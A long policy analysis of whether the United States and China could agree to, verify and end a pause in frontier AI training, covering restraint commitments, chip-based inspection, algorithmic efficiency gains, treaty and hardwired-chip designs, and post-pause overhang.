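A country asked to accept American leadership in AI would want to know how the United States would use that leadership. Patell and Guest examine how the US government could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They call this "restraint", but it differs from capability restraint because the United States could make the promise while developing AI at full speed.

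The promise could still make a joint pause easier. If China believed it, it would have less to fear from an American-led order and so would assign that order a higher *v*. In the worked example, China wants to race whatever happens when *v* is 0.05, but at 0.5 it holds back if it thinks the United States is at least 46 per cent likely to do the same.

A country's commitment is credible when its adversaries believe that the country will keep it. One way to make a commitment credible is to send a costly signal, an action that requires enough sacrifice to reveal a country's intentions or change its incentives. For example, mobilising troops in a crisis shows that a country is willing to make sacrifices to get its way, and also puts it in a better position to fight.

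A government can also tie its hands by making a promise that it would suffer for breaking. For example, it might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, and it would lose its reputation if it broke its word. This works better for a country that has kept similar promises before. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

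Powerful AI makes such promises less believable, partly because of what Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem. A penalty that looks large today may seem small to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. An aggressive government could therefore behave well until it had overwhelming power, then break its promise.

The other is the "type shift" problem, which arises because a country's intentions can change. Its leaders may come to want more as more becomes possible, or new leaders may take office. Trump unintentionally illustrated this in Shenzhen in November 2026, when he told President Xi Jinping that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, The Straits Times). Trump has two years left in the White House, so China would have to judge whether a pause agreement would last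 under his successor. The United States would have similar doubts about China's future leaders.

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival later. These don't rely on good intentions, but some depend on technology that does not yet exist. One step the government could start on sooner is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide how AI models behave.

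The promise may not have to be completely convincing. An adversary is unlikely to be certain that AI can provide decisive power, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. Suppose the adversary puts these chances at 50, 50 and 20 per cent, each conditional on the one before. The overall risk is then 5 per cent. If American promises cut the last figure to 10 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 2.5 per cent, which might be low enough to prevent a war. If the adversary expected to catch up eventually, it would need to trust the promise only until then.

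Patell and Guest argue that reassuring an adversary would directly benefit the United States by lowering the risk of war, so it would not be a needless concession. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win. They conclude that American restraint would be hard to prove if everyone knew the country was about to gain overwhelming power, but easier to prove if there were realistic uncertainty about this.

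### What AI companies have asked for

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned in its report *When AI Builds Itself* that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes this as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or pause, and adds that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before the report.

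Anthropic pledged to slow down only if its rivals did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The pledge did commit Anthropic to little. But it could still give rivals useful information, if they believed it, because a company in a stag hunt prefers to hold back when the others do, whereas one in a prisoner's dilemma would want to race anyway.

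In July, 1,386 employees of several companies made a more limited request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They warn that AI research may soon become too fast for people to control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

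*Pacing the Frontier* does not ask anyone to pause, propose a limit on training, say what evidence should trigger a slowdown, or commit its signatories' employers to anything. This probably helped it attract signatures from people who disagree about pausing. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters in a stag hunt because a hunter's willingness to cooperate is little use if the other hunter doesn't know about it. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

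By November, company leaders were asking for rules that would apply to their competitors. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. OpenAI wanted common industry standards so that companies that spent longer on safety would not be at a disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* OpenAI also proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems could exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before each new threshold. National rules of this kind would not end the race with China.

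### Where governments stand

The US government has wanted to reduce some of AI's risks without giving up its lead. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump does not want to share the American lead with China, and in September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve it. The worked example predicts roughly this behavior for a leading country that thinks the danger is small.

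On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which could make development more careful without slowing it.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

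The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations in September, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls candid and constructive. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. It gave no start date for the channel and, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) explains, left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each country would share.

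Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the US and China to agree to notify each other about incidents, but not to agree on comprehensive rules for AI. Paul Triolo said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship could support. He said America was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

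The White House had said its AI dialogue with China would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. These exchanges could help both governments recognise the same dangers, which they would have to do before agreeing on a pause.

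The summit took place on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither government announced a major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue before the November deadline.

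Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not how capable the systems become. In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

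Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought progress would be easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and suggested that starting there could build mutual trust. That may be sensible, but trust over farm exports might not carry over to AI, where each country has much more to lose if the other cheats.

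In September, leaders at the United Nations also called for limits on the race to superintelligence. In a Future of Life Institute statement, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

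## How long a global pause could be kept

If the United States and China agreed to stop training stronger models, each would want proof that the other had stopped. The pause would be safe only while inspectors could catch a secret project before it built something dangerous. Most proposals rely on tracking computer chips, but a secret project needs fewer chips as algorithms improve, so the inspectors' job gets harder every year. Estimates of how long a pause could last range from a few years to more than ten, partly because nobody knows how fast algorithms would improve during a pause.

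### Why computing power is the easiest thing to control

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled staff and chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms in seconds, and staff carry what they know in their heads, but chips are physical goods that few factories can make. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, gives two main technical reasons to focus on chips: frontier training needs huge amounts of computing power, which have roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, and people can detect work on that scale.

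The supply of new chips depends on a handful of companies. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines, and it buys their mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain. A few governments acting together could therefore cut off almost everyone's supply of new chips, though this would not affect the chips that people already own.

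A serious violation would also be very large. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician Will Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, at a Texas data centre bigger than Central Park. To train a model well beyond Astra in secret, a country would have to take over a similar site and convince everyone for months that it was using the site for something else. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

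Some sceptics think none of this would be enough. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* suggests that a pause fails because nobody can verify frontier capability, and that knowledge cannot be "uninvented" once it spreads. Capability is hard to measure, but inspectors who count chips don't have to measure it. The point about knowledge is harder to answer, because an agreement can't make researchers forget how to train a model.

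### What inspectors could and could not check

At a declared data centre, inspectors could count the chips, compare the total with manufacturers' records and attach devices that reveal tampering. They could also check that the chips were used only for inference, running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas inference can run on small, separate groups. Inspectors could make large-scale training impractical by limiting the connections between groups. Fithian says researchers have done a lot of work on such tools but need more time to make them reliable.

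Inspectors could also look for new ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers reviewing training runs for new methods and keeping logs of training data. These checks could catch a company that used forbidden research in a monitored data centre, but not a team that developed and used a better algorithm in a secret one.

Inference becomes a problem once existing models can do forbidden research themselves. Inspectors would then have to find out what people were asking the models to do. Because inference needs relatively few chips, inspectors could be confident in their findings only if they monitored almost every cluster (a group of chips that work together) able to run such a model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, therefore says that governments can leave inference alone unless somebody builds a catastrophically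 dangerous system. In that case, inspectors must either detect prohibited uses or make sure that chips run only approved, safe models.

A late pause would therefore be harder to verify than an early one. Well before the disempowerment threshold, inspectors could focus on large training runs. Near the threshold, they would also have to monitor how people used existing models. Legitimate safety research would then look much like the capability research they were trying to prevent, because both involve AI agents that write code, run experiments and modify models.

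### How better algorithms wear a pause down

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small for governments to catch. A fixed set of inspections could therefore stop working over time, even if nobody built any more chips.

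Suppose an evader secretly has a fraction *c* of the computing power that produced the frozen frontier, and algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year. The evader can match the frontier after *t* years, where

*t* = ln(1/*c*)/ln(*a*)

The result depends heavily on *a*, which researchers have measured in different ways. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computing power language models needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so efficiency roughly tripled each year. In December 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that efficiency grew about sixfold a year. That month the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, estimated about 60-fold. The table also includes a rate of 1.5, to show what would happen if the pause slowed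 algorithmic progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Evader with 10% of the computing power | With 1% | With 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 68 months | 136 months | 204 months |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 25 months | 50 months | 75 months |
| 6 times (Epoch AI) | 15 months | 31 months | 46 months |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

Each of these rates is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 95 per cent interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, so an evader with 10 per cent of the computing power could need from 17 to 47 months. MIRI's estimate is tentative and measures how fast developers can reproduce a capability that somebody else has already reached. Such developers can learn from a stronger model's answers, and so could an evader during a pause if the strongest models stayed on sale. Those answers would be less useful for going beyond the strongest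 models, so the rate of 60 is more believable for matching a frozen frontier than for passing it.

The table leaves out the months that training takes and assumes the evader starts without a frontier model. A government that kept a secret copy of one wouldn't need to catch up. It could continue training that model, and the other side would have only as long as the extra training took.

Inspectors also have much less time to find a cheat if the pause comes late, when frontier models are already close to being dangerous. Suppose AI systems could disempower humanity only with 10 times the effective computing power of today's frontier models, counting gains from both chips and algorithms. An evader that started with 10 per cent of the frontier's computing power and tripled its effective computing power each year would match the frontier after 25 months and reach the dangerous level after 50.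 If governments had frozen the frontier just below the dangerous level, the evader would reach that level in little more than 25 months.

The evader's hardware may grow too. If companies keep making chips for permitted uses and the evader secretly diverts a constant share of them, hidden computing power rises with the legal supply. If it doubles each year while algorithms become three times as efficient, the evader's effective computing power grows sixfold a year, which shortens the wait from 25 months to 15.

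*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a pause between two leading AI powers. In its model, a country that cheats needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months by the end of the second year, because computing power keeps growing even if everyone complies. The pause protects the other country only if it can discover the cheating and respond before the cheater catches up. If this takes nine months throughout the pause, the other country is safe at first but not after two years.

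The same problem applies to Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers work openly. To stay safe for all five years, the two governments would have to get steadily faster at detecting and responding to violations, or stop the growth in computing power.

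### Why a pause would also slow algorithms

Algorithms may improve more slowly during a pause than they have in the past, when companies were spending heavily on research. Researchers can't be sure that a method works at the frontier until somebody tries it on a large model, and nobody could legally do that during a pause. Companies would also have less reason to pay for research they couldn't use, and fewer scientists would publish methods that an evader could copy.

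Algorithms would still improve somewhat during a pause. Companies would keep looking for cheaper ways to run existing models, and some of those methods might also make training cheaper. AI systems already in use could suggest better algorithms, and researchers could test some of them on small clusters. A secret project could also try ideas that were published before the pause but never tested. Nobody has measured how fast algorithms improve under a ban, so a rate of 1.5 times a year is a guess.

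Governments could compensate for better algorithms by lowering the legal limit on computing power. To keep the strongest model anyone could legally train from improving, they would have to lower the limit as fast as the algorithms' efficiency rose. If efficiency grew 1.5 times a year, the limit after five years would be about an eighth of the original. If it grew three times a year, the limit would be 1/243. A limit that at first affected only the biggest companies could eventually apply to university clusters and then to a few machines in an office. Inspectors would have far more places to visit, and ordinary researchers would have more reason to oppose the pause.

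Lower limits also don't stop anyone who ignores them. They help only if inspectors start looking for smaller clusters too, so each reduction requires a more intrusive search.

### Two designs for a long pause

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues that Carlsmith cites, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop dangerous AI development while keeping today's safe uses. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips introduced in 2022) would have to be registered with the coalition. Larger clusters would move into monitored data centres, and only those centres would receive new chips.

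The treaty also restricts research that would undermine it, including work on making AI more capable in general and on distributed training, which spreads one training run across many separate clusters. With good enough distributed training, an evader could combine dozens of clusters, each too small to attract attention.

The treaty prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. That is far below today's frontier, so a country that went slightly over the limit would still be a long way from building anything new. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years the same cluster could get the same result in under seven months. The coalition would therefore have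 to lower both the training limit and the size at which clusters must register.

The treaty's lead author describes its purpose in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He says people might need a lot of time to learn how to develop AI safely, but some other plans would give them only a couple of months.

More than two dozen researchers proposed the "hardwired pause" in a working paper in October 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which lack some of the operations needed for training. Once there were enough of the new chips, countries would phase out the old ones. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, say in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that this could sustain a global pause for a decade or more, depending on factors such as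 how fast training becomes more efficient.

One way to make such a chip is to build a single approved model permanently into it. The Canadian company Taalas already sells chips with a model built in. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, its first product runs a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion internal settings, which is tiny by frontier standards. Taalas claims the chip runs that model 74 times as fast as one of Nvidia's, but nobody had independently tested this when the article appeared. The chipmaker AMD has since agreed to buy the company. Analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* doubt that many businesses will want chips that become useless when they change models. That would matter less during a pause, because new frontier models would stop appearing.

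However, permanence is a problem if the approved model turns out to be unsafe. Taalas can change the model in chips that are still in the factory, but not in those it has already sold. Its chips accept small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, which might repair some faults but might also let a customer weaken the model's safeguards.

Inference-only chips could still help with training. An evader could use them to write millions of worked examples, then train a new model on them with a smaller number of hidden older chips. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference, since the model has to attempt each task before anyone can score the result. A chip tied to one fixed model would be of limited use for this, because the model changes during training, but a more flexible inference-only chip could do much of the computation.

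A hardwired pause also has to leave safety researchers some chips that can train models, or they could not test new training methods. In the Mint version of their article, Eichengreen and colleagues suggest international "scientific preserves" where people could use such chips for declared, open research. Researchers could do much of the work the pause was meant to allow there, but the preserves would also concentrate valuable hardware where a host government might seize it.

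### Secret projects and existing chips

Both designs have to deal with chips that countries bought before the pause. MIRI's treaty leaves them in use under permanent monitoring. The hardwired pause monitors them for a while and then removes them, so inspectors eventually have less to watch. But until the new chips are ready, the hardwired pause depends on much the same monitoring tools as the treaty.

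Fithian thinks governments could find the great majority of existing chips because they are expensive and leave paper trails. Businesses report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions, for example. Tracing chips through these records should work well against private companies, but less well against a government hiding its own project, which could order its tax officials to keep quiet. Other countries would then have to rely on manufacturers' sales records, satellite images, electricity use and spies.

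Even a small gap in the records could matter. Suppose the world has 10 million training-capable chips and inspectors find 99 per cent of them. If one government has all of the missing 100,000, it has roughly as many as Fithian thinks OpenAI used for Astra. The same chips would be much less dangerous if they were split among hundreds of owners who don't work together, so inspectors would need to know where the largest gaps are as well as how many chips are missing in total.

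Hidden chips also wear out, and a secret project could not easily replace them. If a tenth of them failed each year, an evader would have 35 per cent of the original stock left after ten years. But if algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year, they would be almost 58 times as efficient by then, which would far outweigh the loss. Cutting off new chips stops hidden stocks from growing, but it can't by itself make a ten-year pause safe.

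A secret factory for advanced chips would be much harder to build than a secret data centre. Fithian says China has come closest to having the whole supply chain in one country but still needs foreign parts. He thinks it would be very hard to complete such a chain in secret if both countries' intelligence services were looking for it. This difficulty helps both designs, because both control where new chips go.

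### Withdrawal and enforcement

A country might also leave a pause openly. *AI breakout time* borrows its main idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited Iran's equipment so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb if it broke the agreement. The equivalent for AI is the time a country would need to train a forbidden model after expelling the inspectors. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018. *AI breakout time* attributes the deal's collapse mainly to politics rather than to the design of this limit. If that is right, a well-designed limit still did not keep the parties in the agreement.

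A country that left MIRI's treaty would still have its chips installed in large data centres. It could restart frontier training as soon as it disabled the monitoring equipment, and it might have a stronger model within months, though the coalition would know immediately that something was wrong.

Leaving a completed hardwired pause would be slower, because the country would have to make or buy training-capable chips again. This is the design's biggest advantage over the treaty, but it appears only near the end of the phase-out. Suppose a country starts with a million old chips and retires them at a steady rate over five years. After four years it still has 200,000, twice as many as Astra's training used by Fithian's estimate. Until then, it could leave about as easily as it could leave the treaty. A country considering leaving would also have a reason to do so before its last old chips were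 gone.

Enforcement depends mostly on who is cheating. The coalition could deny chips to a small country and probably stop it from building a frontier system. Fithian thinks export controls could delay the United States or China for a long time, but he says imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than persuading it to agree. The working paper covers only a pause that both countries want, provided each can verify the other's compliance, and does not claim that the plan would last a decade if either refused.

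Eichengreen and colleagues argue that cheating is less tempting in a repeated game, where a country that breaks its word loses the benefits of cooperation later. This is a good reason not to cheat in small ways but a weaker reason not to build superintelligence, because a country that succeeded might no longer need anyone's cooperation, a problem Patell and Guest describe as a "power shift". The fear of losing control of the system might deter a country more than the loss of a treaty.

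They also list several ways their plan could fail. American and Chinese leaders may lack patience, the census of existing chips may be incomplete, and chip factories would need strict monitoring. The companies that own the approved models could also become monopolists, because no newcomer could train a better one. They would then have a financial interest in prolonging the pause, whatever the state of safety research.

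### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly an agreement can fail without verification. It opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people.

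The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but outside scientists could not investigate at the site until after the Soviet Union collapsed. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

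The breach therefore lasted for most of two decades, although it involved a huge organisation and caused a deadly accident. Mistrust made it worse. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was cheating too. Inspections in both countries might have exposed the Soviet programme and corrected that belief. Inspections would serve the same two purposes in an AI pause, since a government that complies needs a way to prove it.

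Frontier training is currently much easier to detect than biological weapons work. Soviet scientists could do that work in ordinary-looking laboratories with legitimate medical purposes, while a project on the scale of Astra needs a vast and unusual building with its own power supply. But research on algorithms is already hard to detect, like biological weapons work, because small teams can do it almost anywhere, and training will become hard to detect too as it needs fewer chips.

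The Soviet example also shows the risk of relying on chance discoveries. Defectors and accidents exposed the programme only after many years. An evader with 10 per cent of the frontier's computing power could catch up in under four years, even at the slowest rate that Ho and colleagues consider plausible.

### A few years or a decade

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith guesses that a global pause could be kept for at least a few years, which is more cautious than the decade claimed for the hardwired pause. The two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because his is a minimum and the decade depends on how fast training efficiency improves.

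The speed of algorithmic progress accounts for much of the gap. The table starts from 100,000 chips, Fithian's lower estimate for Astra, and shows how many chips an evader would later need to train an equally capable model in the same time.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after 3 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 30,000 | 1,700 |
| 3 times | 3,700 | 2 |
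| 6 times | 460 | Fewer than 1 |
| 60 times | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

The smallest figures show how much it would take to keep a pause for a decade, though they are not realistic forecasts, because a chip can hold only so much of a model and efficiency cannot improve at the same rate forever. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a project that uses 3,700 chips after three years, but no chance of finding one that uses two chips after ten. If a pause slows progress to 1.5 times a year, a project would still need about 1,700 chips after a decade, and finding it would be difficult but perhaps possible.

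The hardwired pause has the same problem. It reduces the number of training-capable chips, so an evader has fewer to hide, but a few thousand that escaped the census would be enough at any of these rates. The pause depends on algorithmic progress slowing, the census being nearly complete and both superpowers staying committed. A pause of a few years, the length Carlsmith considers, would survive a moderate failure in any one of these, but not algorithmic progress at MIRI's rate of 60.

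The estimates also depend on what counts as failure. An evader who secretly matches Astra has broken the agreement but may not have endangered humanity. If the frontier were paused well below the disempowerment threshold, the pause could keep preventing a catastrophe for years despite some cheating, but if it were paused just below the threshold, the same cheating could lead to one.

It matters which estimate is more accurate, because safety research may need more than a few years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up the research. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries then to negotiate something like Plan A or MIRI's treaty. If China refused and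 was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. If he is right about how long the research will take, a verified three-year pause would not be enough unless the two governments could extend it.

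## What builds up during a pause, and how to end it

During a ban on training stronger models, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better algorithms, so the longer a pause lasts, the further AI could jump afterwards. This build-up is called an overhang. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, explains the worry. After a five-year ban, developers could immediately train models with far more computing power, and capability might rise extremely fast until it returned to its old trend.

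### Chips, algorithms and unused tools

Chips build up during a pause because companies still need them to run existing models, and companies could use most of them for training once the pause ended. The chips also improve. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, in which the campaign group answers objections to its own proposal, quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Nora Belrose. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, a dollar will buy 16 times as much after ten years. After one year it would buy only about 1.3 times as much, so in a short pause the number of chips companies buy matters more than how much the chips improve.

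Better algorithms build up as a stock of untested methods, which developers could try on large models as soon as the ban ended.

Developers may also find new ways to use existing models. A forum commenter on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* expected them to spend a pause building simulators for testing robots, software that lets any model control any robot, and marketplaces for combining many small models. A stronger model released after the pause could use all of this at once.

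New tools and extra chips can raise the danger even before the pause ends, because a company could use them to run more copies of its existing models. A late pause may therefore have to limit how companies use their models as well as how they train them.

### How much delay is left after developers catch up

Suppose governments stop frontier training for 12 months, during which chips and algorithms advance at half their normal speed. When the pause ends, developers have six months' worth of unused progress. If they take three months to use it, while chips and algorithms advance at normal speed again, the frontier advances by nine months' worth in those three months. From then on, it is only six months behind where it would have been without the pause.

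If a pause lasts *P* months and the inputs advance at a fraction *u* of their normal speed, the overhang is *uP* months and the lasting delay is (1 − *u*)*P* months. If developers catch up in *c* months, they progress at 1 + *uP*/*c* times the normal pace during that time.

The table shows how the result depends on what continues during the pause. It assumes that the computing power used for frontier training normally grows fourfold a year, that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and that developers catch up in three months.

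| During a 12-month pause | Overhang | Lasting delay | Pace while catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms advance normally | 12 months | None | 5 times normal |
| Chips advance normally, algorithms improve 1.5 times | 8.7 months | 3.3 months | 3.9 times |
| Both advance at half speed | 6 months | 6 months | 3 times |
| No growth in chips, algorithms advance normally | 5.3 months | 6.7 months | 2.8 times |
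| No growth in chips, algorithms improve 1.5 times | 2 months | 10 months | 1.7 times |

On these assumptions, stopping the growth in chips preserves more of the delay than slowing algorithms, and chip production is also much easier to inspect. Three months is probably too short for the catch-up, because developers would have to prepare data centres, and large training runs take months. If the catch-up took a year, the pace in the half-speed example would be 1.5 times normal instead of three times.

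### What a sudden restart could cost

During the catch-up after a pause, safety researchers would have less time to study each new model, and society would have less time to get used to it. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker systems. In his most extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, at which point no government could control it.

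One reply is that researchers can still do safety work during the pause. In the half-speed example, developers need 15 months instead of nine to make nine months' worth of progress. Researchers gain 12 months with today's models but lose six with the more capable models that follow. The pause therefore helps only if a month with the later models is worth less than two months with today's. If it is worth 2.7, as in the earlier illustration of AI-assisted research, the six lost months are worth about 16 months with today's models, more than the 12 gained, and the pause does more harm than good.

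This strengthens the case for a late pause, because researchers would then spend the 12 months on the models most worth studying. But the jump in capabilities after the pause would also start closer to the disempowerment threshold. If developers made nine months' worth of progress in three, they could go well past the threshold before anyone had examined the models in between.

Governments could shrink the overhang by including chips and research in the pause, as PauseAI proposes.

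Governments could also lift the pause in steps by gradually raising the legal limit on training. If they held progress to twice the normal pace, developers would use up a six-month overhang in six months. At 1.5 times the normal pace, it would take a year. If governments allowed only the normal pace, they would keep the full 12 months of delay for as long as the limit held. Inspectors would have to keep enforcing the limit after the pause formally ended. A country that left the agreement could use its whole overhang at once.

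### Evidence from other technologies

AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhangs and found no good example. It counted a case as an overhang if an outside event, such as a war or a new law, stopped progress in a technology while an important input kept improving, and progress then sped up.

The land speed record came closest to catching up after an interruption. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and rapid gains followed for two years, but the record stalled again just short of its old trend. Few people spent much money on the record, so it is weak evidence about AI, which attracts hundreds of billions of dollars.

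Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, because progress paused and then fully caught up. However, the pause had a technical cause. The next generation needed three design changes at once, so engineers took longer to produce it and gained more when they succeeded.

AI Impacts suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare. First, governments seldom lift temporary bans completely. In 1974 biologists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed them under strict guidelines after a conference the following year. Second, a ban drives away investors and skilled staff, who may not come back. Third, if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for an input, as AI does for chips, that input will improve more slowly during the ban.

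Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a post on a personal investment blog, assumes, but does not show, that AI would progress at only half its unrestricted rate after a pause from 2028 to 2030, instead of catching up. Its model also predicts that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would immediately fall by about 28 per cent. A fall that large would make it much harder for developers to pay for the chips that an overhang requires.

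Investors would have less reason to leave if the pause covered only training, because companies could still sell existing models and would still need chips to run them. A pause that became permanent, as some argue bans usually do, would avoid an overhang but create a different problem.

In the forum discussion, a commenter proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a counterexample. The treaty limited warship construction while aircraft continued to improve, and by the commenter's count, the strength of the American aircraft carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. The post's author found the available naval tonnage figures too unreliable to settle the matter. A naval historian they had consulted thought the carrier fleet grew because of the war, which seems the more natural explanation.

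Another commenter said that AI researchers have often set new records soon after getting better hardware. The commenter gave no data, but the example is more relevant than cars or ships. Few of the technologies in the search had ever gone through a pause imposed from outside, so the lack of examples is a reason to doubt that a full catch-up is likely, but it doesn't show that one couldn't happen.

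### Rules for ending a pause

The simplest way to end a pause is to fix the end date in advance. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a set period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. People who fear a permanent ban might accept a fixed-length pause more readily than an open-ended one. But the date may arrive before anyone has made the next models safe, and companies that know the date can stockpile chips to use once the pause ends.

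PauseAI wants the pause to last until experts and the public broadly agree that people know how to develop frontier AI safely, rather than for a fixed time. This would prevent one optimistic company from deciding for everyone when to end it. However, somebody has to choose whose agreement counts, and experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is may never agree that it is safe.

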